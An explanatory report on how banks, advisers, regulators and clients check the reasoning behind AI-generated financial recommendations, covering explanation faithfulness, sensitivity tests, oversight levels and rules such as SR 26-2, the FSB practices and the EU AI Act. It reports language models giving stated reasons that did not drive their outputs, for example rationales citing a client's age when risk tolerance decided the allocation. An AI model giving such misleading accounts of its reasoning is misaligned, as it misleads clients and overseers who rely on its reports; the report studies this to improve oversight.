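# Who checks the reasoning behind AI-generated financial recommendations

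## The recommendation, its stated reasons and the people meant to check them

Banks, lenders, investment advisers and general-purpose chatbots use artificial intelligence (AI) to propose financial actions, such as approving a loan, buying a fund or moving a pension. Such a proposal is a *recommendation*. It usually comes with a *justification*, which is the set of stated reasons for it, in words or figures. The person who must decide whether to act can normally read the justification but cannot examine the model behind the recommendation.

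The practice is still spreading. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues reported in *Managing explanations* (Bank for International Settlements, 2025) that financial institutions used AI mostly for internal work and were cautious about using it with customers. They expected that caution to fade as firms tried to save time and money.

A justification can describe the client accurately but misstate why the model made its decision. For example, a borrower may have high debts, but if the model rejected her for another reason, checking her debts will not reveal that.

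### Where the recommendation comes from, and where the reasons come from

One kind of recommendation comes from a predictive model that scores borrowers. A lender enters an applicant's income, debts and payment history, and the model returns a number, typically an estimate of the chance of default. A cut-off turns the number into a recommendation to lend or refuse. If the model is a small decision tree, a loan officer can read the reasons by following its branches. If it is a deep neural network, thousands of parameters or more interact in non-linear ways, and the officer can't read the reasons from them. The lender then runs a separate method on the model's output, such as SHAP or LIME, to estimate how much each input counted. Alternatively, a counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the result. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote one in which an applicant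 with an income of £30,000 is told that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The justification therefore comes from a different procedure than the recommendation, and nothing guarantees that the two match.

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, produces a recommendation and its stated reasons in the same way. It generates text piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from the most likely candidates, which is why the same question can get different answers. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) put such models in the role of financial adviser. Each model received a client profile and a menu of 20 investment products, and had to return percentages adding up to 100 together with a rationale. The required output format put the percentage for each product before the reason for it. The reason therefore cannot have produced the percentage, whereas text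 that a model generates before its answer, known as its *chain of thought*, can influence the answer.

An agent is a language model that can act, for example by querying a database, routing a client to a department or placing an order. Its recommendation may be one step in a longer workflow, and the next step may follow without anyone reading the reasons. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) examines one such step at the bank BNY, using invented clients. The model matched each client to one of 13 human advisers and named the three client characteristics that had most influenced its choice. An operator or another piece of software might use those characteristics to diagnose an error or to decide whether a case needs a second look. The stated reasons would then help steer the system, which demands more of them than reassuring a client does.

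### Four words that are easy to confuse

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define *explainability* as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, and *interpretability* as the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings. A decision tree is both explainable and interpretable, while a neural network with a SHAP chart attached is somewhat explainable but barely interpretable. Usage varies: the US standards institute NIST more or less swaps the two definitions, and many academics treat the words as synonyms. Both properties are matters of degree, so when a supervisor asks whether a model is explainable, the correct answer may be "to a certain extent".

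*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from its *plausibility*, how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either without the other.

There is a well-documented case from arithmetic. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happened inside the company's model Claude as it added 36 and 59. One path in the network computed the rough size of the sum while a parallel path worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. Asked how it had got there, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Any teacher would accept that account, and the sum is correct. But the researchers found a different calculation. Anthropic's guess is that the model picked up its explanations of arithmetic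 from text that people had written, and had to develop its way of doing arithmetic without such hints. (The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, so the picture of what did happen is itself partial.)

Jacovi and Goldberg concluded from this distinction that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, which is a problem for anyone whose job is to read rationales. People need the explanation because they don't already understand the model, so they can only report whether it sounds right. Better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. They described a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights and would perform better, even though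 the highlights would not show how the system reached its answers.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process, so they measure faithfulness indirectly, using proxies that rest on different assumptions and can produce different results. Jacovi and Goldberg called perfect faithfulness a "unicorn" and argued for a graded measure of whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task and type of input. That seems the right standard for finance too. If *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) is right, however, the way developers train language models favours explanations that sound good over accurate ones.

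### A client of 61

A hypothetical client is 61, plans to retire in four years, and reports a high tolerance for risk on the questionnaire. A language model recommends that she hold 80% of her savings in equities. The stated rationale is that she still has room for growth at 61, with four years of earnings ahead and perhaps decades of retirement to pay for.

An adviser might find 80% somewhat aggressive, but it reads as advice tailored to her. The question is whether her age and time horizon affected the recommendation.

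Pawar and colleagues distinguished two ways a factor can matter. It is *necessary* if changing it changes the output, and *sufficient* if keeping it while removing the other changeable information preserves the output. To test the advice to the 61-year-old client, a checker could change her age to 35 and her horizon to thirty years, leave everything else alone, and ask again several times, because the output can vary by chance. If the model still proposes 80% equities, the age and horizon cited in its rationale were not necessary to the advice. The checker could then restore them and set her risk tolerance to low. If the equity share drops to 30%, her risk tolerance drove the advice, although the rationale never mentioned it.

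Running this test does not require knowing the right portfolio. Ross and Lo made the same point about their own study, which examined *input sensitivity*, the amount by which a recommendation changes when a given fact changes. They argued that reasonable advisers disagree about allocations, but that the correct rule, whatever it is, should not depend on only one fact about the client.

There is reason to doubt the rationale in her case. Ross and Lo collected recommendations for 1,000 synthetic clients and fitted a surrogate model, a simpler model that approximates how the complex one decides. For the equity share, self-reported risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the surrogate's weight with the older model GPT-4o and 55% with GPT-5.4. The profiles were artificial and all the models came from one company, so the percentages may not carry over to a product that a bank runs. The pattern is still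 worrying because suitability standards cover both the client's willingness to take risk, which she has stated, and her capacity for it, which depends on her resources, her need for cash and the time she has to recover from a loss. Four years is a short time to recover, and a rationale that cites this horizon gives the impression that somebody weighed her capacity, when the 80% may rest almost entirely on her willingness.

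### Why she cannot simply ask

The client has no access to the model's workings, and often her adviser's firm has none either. Firms generally buy large language models because they lack the money and computing power to build them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that vendors may decline to explain how a proprietary model works or how they trained it. Even Anthropic, which has every parameter of Claude, says it does not understand how its models do most of what they do. Its researchers needed a few hours to make sense of the traced computation for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a client file with a product menu is much longer.

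Most clients and many loan officers also have no training in statistics, and it is unclear how much training would help. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a theory of cognitive load according to which people can follow only about seven rules or nodes at once. This is one reason explanations for laypeople tend to be simple counterfactuals ("with 15% less debt you would have got the mortgage"), which a customer can use without understanding the model.

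The obvious next step is to type "Why 80%?". A language model answers this question as it answers any other, by generating new text. It can draw on the conversation so far, including her age, horizon, risk tolerance and the first rationale, but there is no record of how much each fact affected the recommendation. The reply will probably mention age and horizon again, but the repetition doesn't confirm that they led to the 80% figure. As Pawar and colleagues point out, a model can return the same ranking of reasons every time while its output depends more on something else.

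People can also give reasons that do not explain their choices. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an experiment on choosing between faces, in which many participants did not notice that the researchers had switched their choice and gave reasons for preferring a face they had not picked.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that results are mixed on whether models have some inside knowledge of their own computation. In one study, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' statements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-ran two kinds of experiment that had seemed to show introspection. In the first, models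 predicted labels derived from their own internal states, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well. In the second, models had to detect whether someone had tampered with their internal states, but they often reported tampering when the researchers had only altered the prompt. Singh and colleagues concluded that the evidence does not yet establish self-monitoring. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) addresses a similar concern, that a prompted explanation may bear no relation to the computation behind a decision, and examines whether training could fix this.

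The stated reasons still have some value. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether an observer who reads a model's explanation can better predict how that model will answer a slightly different question. Across 18 models, reading the explanation removed between 11% and 37% of the observer's errors. But 5% to 15% of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die instead of steering into four women, on the stated principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it steered into the men. The observers were themselves language models, and none of the questions concerned a portfolio. A client who asks a model for its reasons therefore gets some evidence about the model, but she can't tell whether the explanation she receives is one of the misleading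 ones.

### Who is placed to look

Several other people stand between the model and her savings. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe most of them in their account of how banks control model risk. The table runs from the developer who builds the model to the customer who lives with the result. It covers the case where she is a client of a regulated firm.

| Checker | What this person can see | What usually stays out of sight |
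|---|---|---|
| Developer | Design, training data and parameters; can run the model at will | Why billions of parameters yield one particular answer; how clients fare afterwards |
| Independent validator | Documentation and test results; can run the model on chosen cases | The inside of a model that the firm has bought from a vendor |
| Adviser or loan officer | The client's file, the recommendation, the justification, and often the client in person | What the model would have proposed for a different client |
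| Compliance staff | Samples of files, the firm's policies, complaints | Whether the reasons on file drove the outcome |
| Auditor | Whether the firm followed its own procedures | In many cases, the merits of the model itself |
| Supervisor | What firms report or hand over on request, across many firms | Individual recommendations, and much of what vendors know |
| Customer | The recommendation, the justification and her own circumstances | Nearly everything else |

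The most important division here is between people who can rerun the model on altered inputs and people who only receive its output. A developer or validator can ordinarily change a client's age to 35 and see whether the recommendation changes. The adviser receives one file with one rationale, and compliance staff receive many such files. Ross and Lo stress that each recommendation may be fluent and sensible on its own, and that the model's dependence on a single fact shows only across many clients. The adviser, who knows the client best, is therefore badly placed to notice that the model has ignored most of what the adviser knows about her.

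They also want different things explained. Developers, validators and supervisors mostly need to know how the model behaves in general, while the customer wants her own 80% explained. An explanation that meets one of these needs may be of little use for the other.

If she consults a general chatbot at home, most of the checkers listed in the table are absent, leaving only her and the developer. But she can change her age in the prompt and ask again to see whether the recommendation changes, which a bank's customer normally cannot do. She may not think to try this.

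### How much say the human has

Even a well-informed checker needs the power to stop a bad recommendation. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of securities regulators, sorted arrangements by that power in a toolkit for supervisors in May 2026. The toolkit is non-binding and, as Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) notes, covers everything from older machine learning to agents. A legal bulletin on Mondaq sets out its four levels of human involvement, which are easy to apply to the client of 61:

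- Human in control: the system cannot act alone. Her adviser reads the proposal of 80% and uses it or ignores it at his discretion.
- Human in the loop: the system acts only if a person approves. It prepares the order, and nothing happens until the adviser agrees.
- Human on the loop: the system acts unless a person disapproves. The order goes through if the adviser is busy, on holiday or unsure.
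- Human out of the loop: the system acts without human involvement. It moves her savings into equities, and she finds out from her statement.

The scale measures how much authority the overseer has, but not how much they know. An adviser in the loop who sees only the rationale can veto a recommendation but has no good way of telling when to do so. IOSCO warns that human overseers tend to rely too much on AI and may be unable to oversee some processes adequately, and it wants firms to ask whether the overseer knows enough about the system's design and limits to do the job. Agents make that job harder because more components mean more places where something can go wrong before a person sees any result. An order for 80% equities may reach the adviser's screen several steps after the system misread the client's retirement date.

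## What rules and supervisory guidance require to be checked, and by whom

An adviser who can refuse a recommendation still needs a way to judge it. Bank supervisors have mostly given that job to specialists elsewhere in the firm, whom they expect to test a model before staff rely on it and to keep testing it afterwards. Regulators of investment advice hold the adviser or broker to a duty towards each client, whatever tool produced the recommendation. Most of these rules predate language models that can write a fluent rationale for a portfolio, and supervisors and regulators are now deciding, at different speeds, how far the old checks apply.

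### What US supervisors expect of validators

From April 2011, US bank supervisors worked from a letter known as SR 11-7. It dealt with *model risk*, the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because it relied on a model's output. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the letter. The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

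Its central idea is *effective challenge*, which means critical analysis by experts who can get a model changed. They need the skill to find faults, the independence to report them and enough standing that others act on their reports. Even a skilled validator lacks independence if her bonus depends on lending volume. The agencies are flexible about where validators sit in the bank's organisation because they hold that the quality of a review depends on its rigour. Internal auditors then judge whether the whole process works, without repeating the validators' tests.

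When a validator reviews a model that estimates a borrower's chance of default, she checks its *conceptual soundness*, meaning its design, assumptions and choice of data. If the model is a simple regression, she can check whether each input moves the estimate in a sensible direction. For example, more missed payments should raise the estimated risk. She can't do this with a neural network, and the agencies accept that. Where a review of the theory is impractical, they suggest other assessments, such as interpretability measures or *benchmarking*, which compares the model's output with that of other models.

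The concession is reasonable, but benchmarking shows only whether models agree. Two models may give a borrower the same score because both were trained on the same skewed loan records.

*Outcomes analysis* compares the model's outputs with what later happened. If the model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default, about 30 should default. If 60 do, the bank has reason to adjust or rebuild the model. *Ongoing monitoring* checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients and markets change. Together they are a strong check on the estimates, because whether borrowers repay doesn't depend on anyone's explanation of how the model works. However, the bank can't check its estimates for applicants it refused, because it never learns whether they would have repaid.

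It also does little to test the reasons given for a decision. A model can predict defaults well across 1,000 borrowers even if the lender gives one rejected applicant a false reason for the refusal. The agencies do not ask validators to compare the reasons an applicant receives with what drove the decision. Even the strong check is weaker for a retirement portfolio. The client of 61 may live another thirty years, and good returns on her 80% in equities would not show that the advice suited her, because she may have been lucky.

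Many banks buy their models from vendors, and the agencies recognise that a vendor may not disclose the code, data or method. The agencies still expect the bank to validate the model, using its own staff or outsiders, and to understand its design, development data and performance. It remains unclear how a bank can understand a design that the vendor won't disclose. Outcomes analysis is more practical in such cases, because the bank can compare the model's outputs with actual results without knowing how the model works.

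The guidance does not directly bind anyone, and the agencies state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. A bank that skips validation therefore breaks no rule by doing so, but it may face action if the omission leads to practices that examiners consider unsafe.

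The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, also withdrew a booklet from the OCC's handbook for examiners. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited the 2021 edition of that booklet as one of the few texts that explicitly address explainability. In it, the OCC told examiners to check whether a bank's risk ratings accounted for explainability, and it wanted someone to determine whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. In the new guidance, interpretability measures are one option among several.

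### Language models fall outside the guidance

A footnote to SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, including language models, and agentic AI because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI, such as a neural network that scores borrowers, but not a language model that proposes 80% in equities. Even without the footnote, the guidance would fit a written rationale poorly, because the agencies define a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates.

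The footnote refers banks to their own risk management and governance for anything the guidance leaves out. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objected that bankers would have to sort out many concerns about agents for themselves. The agencies had some reason for caution, because outcomes analysis needs an outcome, and it is often hard to say what that would be for a chatbot's answer. But banks were already using these models, and the exclusion left them without an agreed set of tests.

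In April the OCC announced that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request creates no duties and only collects comments before the agencies decide whether to act. The OCC's spring report on risks repeated the phrase "in the near future", according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, and there is no public sign that the agencies have issued the request since. The FDIC did publish a separate request, described in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, but it is about examinations of banks' information technology, not model risk.

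Examiners have been questioning banks privately about AI. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* cited unnamed sources who described requests to map the use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, and questions about human oversight and "kill switches". The sources said the agencies were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management, which is in tension with the footnote. By October, examiners were also asking whether banks could track and audit an agent's decisions and whether people remained involved in the key ones, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The agencies did not comment on either report.

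In November the OCC went further on its own and gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI. (Following a recent executive order, the OCC (2026) calls the technology "Super Intelligence", a term it applies even to customer-service chatbots.) The framework has sixteen components, including human approval, testing, documentation and independent challenge. The OCC suggests that examiners rank systems by the possible consequences of failure, the authority the bank has given them to act and the degree of human oversight, more than by technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start a payment may deserve more attention than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

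This ranking suits agents better than the older approach does, because it directs attention to what the system can do to a client. It is less certain that it will lead anyone to test a rationale. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* explains that the OCC created no new requirements or supervisory expectations and does not require banks to assess themselves against the framework. For banks, the article highlights records good enough to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions, as well as procedures to suspend the system or reverse the harm. An examiner with such records could establish that the system proposed 80% and that an adviser approved it at 10:42. She could also read the stated reasons, but she would need other evidence to know whether they were the real ones.

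### Explainability by implication

Few national authorities outside the US have written guidance on model risk. For their September 2025 paper, published by the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found documents to review from only five countries: Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only a couple of these documents mention explainability. The others imply it by requiring boards to understand models well enough to challenge them, developers to document the theory, assumptions and logic, and independent validators to judge whether the design is sound. Each of these tasks is hard if nobody can explain the model.

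The implied demand to check a model's reasoning is greatest where the bank is least able to meet it, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call somewhat ironic. Supervisors want banks to rate each model by risk and to check the riskier ones more often and more thoroughly. The rating rises with the importance of the use, the possible effect on customers and the model's complexity. An opaque model that decides on mortgages scores high on all three, so its reasoning gets the most demanding review, while a short decision tree that sorts internal mail gets very little. It is hard to see how a risk-based system could do otherwise, since relaxing the review for the models that are hardest to review would be worse.

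Authorities disagree more openly about models from vendors. In the 2011 letter, US supervisors allowed banks to rely on benchmarking and *sensitivity analysis*, which tests how far outputs move when inputs change. Japan's regulator accepts validation based on the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is the strictest, saying that a bank must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose if it does not fully understand the model. Read literally, that would rule out every large language model on the market, because even their developers do not fully understand them.

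The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, published supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023. The PRA describes explainability as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, and it lists a lack of explainability among the things that make a model complex. A bank that follows the statement will therefore tend to rate an opaque model as riskier. The PRA also expects banks to understand a model's merits and limitations and to communicate them to the people who use it. Most validators' reports do not do this if the loan officer never sees them. The PRA's definition of a model includes those with qualitative outputs, so SS1/23 can cover a language model's written recommendation, while SR 26-2 does not. The statement applies only to firms with permission to use internal models for their capital requirements, so many smaller lenders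 are outside it.

All of this guidance protects the bank from its models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that it does not explicitly cover what the bank owes to customers affected by them. Other texts cover those duties. Singapore's principles on AI in finance, for example, call for channels through which customers can ask about AI-driven decisions, appeal against them and request a review. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a solely automated decision that significantly affects them. A customer who uses such a right still depends on the bank's ability to explain the model.

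### Should a better model be excused from explanation?

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think that supervisors should be able to waive explainability requirements for an opaque model if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models and its shortfall in explainability is limited. Supervisors would also consider how risky the use is. Without a waiver, a bank might be forbidden to use an opaque model that predicts defaults clearly better than any model a loan officer could follow. It would then go on lending to some people who can't repay and refusing some who could.

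In return, the bank would frequently test whether the model's outputs stay consistent, sometimes with outside testers. It would also monitor the outputs and strengthen human oversight. It might install *circuit breakers*, which automatically halt the model in extreme conditions, and it would have to be ready to drop the model quickly where consumers had much to lose. For models that calculate a bank's required capital, the suggested safeguards are to restrict them to certain risks or set a stricter floor under the result.

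The main argument for this is the gain in accuracy, and another is that people can misjudge a good model when they rely on intuition. Under the rules for capital models, results should be "plausible and intuitive", according to a report by the Dutch central bank and markets regulator that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite. But an AI model's unintuitive results can turn out to be the better estimates, and a supervisor who trusts only models that make sense to her would lose them.

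One objection to waivers is that the gain may not exist. Canada's bank supervisor and the Global Risk Institute have questioned whether complex models always predict better than interpretable ones. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that sets standards for financial authorities, describes a large bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business, expecting it to beat the existing one. The new model did not consistently do better in tests, its training data were unrepresentative, and it was harder to assess, so the bank postponed it and kept the old one. But this is more a reason to require proof of the gain, as the waiver does, than a reason to reject waivers.

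Performance tests rely on past cases, but an explanation is most useful when new cases stop resembling them. For example, a credit model might learn to favour employees of one large local factory because they have always repaid. Outcomes analysis would show excellent results until the factory closed. A validator who could see the model's reliance on the factory would recognise the risk in advance. Otherwise, the bank would learn of it from the defaults, and a circuit breaker would help only if someone had chosen the right thing to measure.

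Extra human oversight is also a doubtful substitute for explanation. A reviewer who can't tell why a model refused a loan won't learn the reason by spending more time on the refusal. She can assess the file herself and catch gross errors, which is useful, but this repeats the assessment rather than checking the model's reasoning. A supervisor would also need to measure the shortfall in explainability before deciding that it was limited, yet Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves report that there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.

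The waiver still seems defensible for credit scoring, because defaults show up within a few years and a bank can run a simple model alongside the complex one and compare them. But the waiver doesn't carry over to the language model that advises the 61-year-old client. Nobody can show that its portfolios are unambiguously better without an agreed right answer to compare them with, and Singapore's central bank has reported this difficulty for some newer uses of generative AI.

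### Checking the people who check

The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) sets out twelve practices for financial firms that adopt AI. The FSB opened a consultation on them in June 2026 and published the final text on 15 October. The document is a reference for boards and senior managers, and the FSB does not intend it as an international standard. It covers language models and agents throughout, so it addresses much of what SR 26-2 leaves out, but it has even less force than SR 26-2.

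The FSB's consultation text comes close to the waiver proposal on explainability but doesn't go as far. It says firms should understand how explainable each system is and weigh that against performance. An opaque model may be acceptable for detecting fraud, while lending and insurance decisions may need more explanation. If a system can't be explained well enough, the FSB lists *compensating controls*: narrower permitted uses, comparison with a rival model, stress tests, better data governance, more validation and closer human scrutiny. If these can't bring the risk within the firm's tolerance, the firm should consider a more explainable system even if it performs worse. But each firm sets its own tolerance, so a firm that accepts more risk can follow the practice with a more opaque model than a cautious firm would use. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους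 AI agents* (2026) reports that the final version keeps the choice between more explainable AI and compensating controls.

The FSB goes into more detail on human oversight, which it counts as meaningful only if the overseer has the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. In SR 26-2, the US agencies already warn of misaligned incentives between the people who build models and those who validate them. The FSB applies the same concern to the people who review a system's outputs. For example, an adviser whose manager counts approvals per hour has a reason to approve recommendations. The FSB suggests rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions, and it wants firms to track how often people override the system and study the pattern. If a reviewer approves every recommendation unchanged, the firm should investigate whether she is rubber-stamping. After launch, staff who had no part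 in designing the system should monitor it.

It is hard to tell from an override rate alone whether an adviser is checking recommendations effectively. An adviser who approves 100 out of 100 may not be reviewing them, or they may all have been good. To tell the difference, the firm needs an independent judgement of at least some of the cases. A compliance officer could slip a few recommendations with known faults into the queue and see whether the adviser stops them. The FSB expects firms to assess whether their overseers are effective, though it does not go as far as suggesting such a test.

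The consultation text recommends recording each step an agent takes, including the data it used and its reasoning at each decision point. The FSB rightly describes the benefit as less than full explainability. A log of database queries is good evidence of what the agent looked at, but the agent's written reasoning is generated text like any other rationale, and a reviewer should give it less weight than the log.

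The final version is stricter about agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB now describes more intensive oversight as critical in higher-risk uses and tells firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. It also replaced a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" with advice to recognise that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. Because of such changes, an agent's past record may be a weaker basis for trust than an employee's.

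In Project Noor, the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements is working with authorities in Hong Kong, the UK and Saudi Arabia on a prototype tool that supervisors could use to examine how a bank's AI models work. If the tool works, supervisors will depend less on banks' accounts of their own models.

### Advice to investors in the United States

Brokers and investment advisers are responsible for each recommendation they make to a client. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest, a broker must have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation is in the retail customer's best interest, given the customer's investment profile, which includes age, time horizon, need for cash and tolerance for risk. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which also requires advice to be in the client's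 best interest, based on a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives.

These duties concern the advice and the human's grounds for it. The law does not require an explanation of how the model arrived at 80%. A broker has his own basis for the recommendation if he works through the client's four-year horizon and her need for cash and concludes that 80% suits her. He does not obviously have one if he approves it because the rationale mentions her horizon. The two files look alike, though, because the rationale includes the facts that the regulation lists, so a compliance officer who reads either one later will see what appears to be a record of careful consideration.

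The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, applies its existing rules to generative AI, including the duty to supervise staff and their communications. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* suggests that firms keep logs of prompts and outputs, record which model version they used, have people review outputs, and check regularly for errors and bias. It also warns that an AI agent's multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace or explain. A firm could use the logs to reconstruct single cases and, with a few thousand of them, to look for the pattern that Ross and Lo found, in which recommendations varied with risk tolerance and little else.

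IOSCO's toolkit for securities supervisors, with its question about how much the human overseer knows, points the same way.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is a binding law written specifically for AI. It reserves its heaviest duties for *high-risk* systems, and its high-risk list includes only two financial uses: assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, with an exception for detecting fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Investment advice is not on the list. A bank in Paris that uses a language model to score the 61-year-old client for a mortgage is therefore using a high-risk system, but the same model is ordinarily not high-risk when the bank uses it to propose her portfolio.

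For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires the developer to design the product so that a person can oversee it. That person must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system, and must remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires the firm that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This division is sensible because neither party can do the whole job. A bank can train its loan officers, for example, but it can't add an explanation of the output if the developer didn't build one.

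Article 86 lets a customer ask the firm for clear and meaningful explanations of a listed high-risk system's part in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when the decision is based on the system's output, has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and in her view harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Of these regimes' provisions, this one comes closest to giving the affected person a check of her own, but it doesn't specify how anyone would establish that the explanation is faithful. A refused borrower can tell whether an explanation is clear, but it will still mislead her if the bank's post hoc method has picked out the wrong factor.

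The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus had delayed the duties for the listed uses, including credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law also delayed the duties for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

| Regime | Who checks | What they check | Are language models covered? |
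|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US banks) | Independent experts, in-house or external | Design, outcomes and continuing performance | No |
| OCC framework (US national banks) | Bank examiners | Permitted use, consequences of failure, human controls, records | Yes, but with no new requirements |
| SS1/23 (larger UK banks) | Validators independent of the developers; the board | Soundness, limits and complexity, including explainability | Yes, if they meet the definition of a model |
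| FSB practices (international) | The firm's staff, managers and board | Explainability, performance and the quality of human review | Yes, but not binding |
| IOSCO toolkit (securities) | Supervisors, through questions to firms | How much control and knowledge the human overseer has | Yes, but not binding |
| Regulation Best Interest and FINRA rules (US brokers) | The broker and the firm's supervisory staff | Whether the recommendation serves this customer | Yes, the duties apply whatever the tool |
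| EU AI Act | A competent person at the firm that uses the system; the customer can ask for an explanation | The output, and whether to override it | Yes, for individual credit scoring and life and health insurance |

### The chatbot at home

Most of these duties fall on firms that a financial regulator supervises. The *regulatory perimeter* is the boundary between activities that need the regulator's authorisation and those that do not. In the UK, under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a business generally needs authorisation to advise people on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, but not to explain what an equity fund is.

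A general-purpose chatbot can move from general information to a personal recommendation in one conversation. A 61-year-old client might start by asking how pensions work and end up with a named fund and a percentage to invest. The chatbot's developer did not build it as a financial adviser, normally has no authorisation to give financial advice, and may warn users in its terms not to treat the answers as advice. The client will probably act on the answer, but it is harder to say whether it legally counts as regulated advice.

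If a chatbot's developer is outside the regulatory perimeter, no financial regulator requires anyone to test the recommendation or judge whether it suits the client. A client who loses money on an unsuitable recommendation from an authorised adviser can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. The ombudsman ordinarily could not help if the same recommendation came from a chatbot whose developer is not authorised.

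## What firms and consumers report about checking in practice

A rule can make someone responsible for checking a model, but the check may still be poor or never happen. The simplest way to find out is to ask firms, as UK authorities have now done four times. The Bank of England published the latest results on 26 October 2026 in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers.

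### Who answered

Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded said they use AI, up from 75% in the 2024 survey of 118 firms. It says the two figures should be compared with care because the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions have both changed. Some of the rise may therefore reflect who replied. Most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full 2026 survey, so the results describe those firms and not the whole sector.

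Other figures count systems instead of firms, and a few firms reported a large share of those systems. Ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems in the survey and 62% of the *high-materiality* (most important) ones, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Almost half of the firms reported ten systems or fewer, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). Percentages of systems therefore depend heavily on what those ten respondents counted as a system.

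| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 75% | 86% |
| Systems that use foundation models (2024) or generative AI (2026) | 17% | 56% |
| Systems from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| High-materiality systems from third parties | 35% | 53% |
| Systems that firms rate as high-materiality | 16% | 7% |

The second row compares foundation models with generative AI, two categories that overlap but aren't identical. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that firms can adapt to many tasks, and most generative AI runs on one. In the last row, the share of high-materiality systems fell even though their number rose, because firms added minor systems faster. The drop therefore doesn't show that firms moved AI away from important work.

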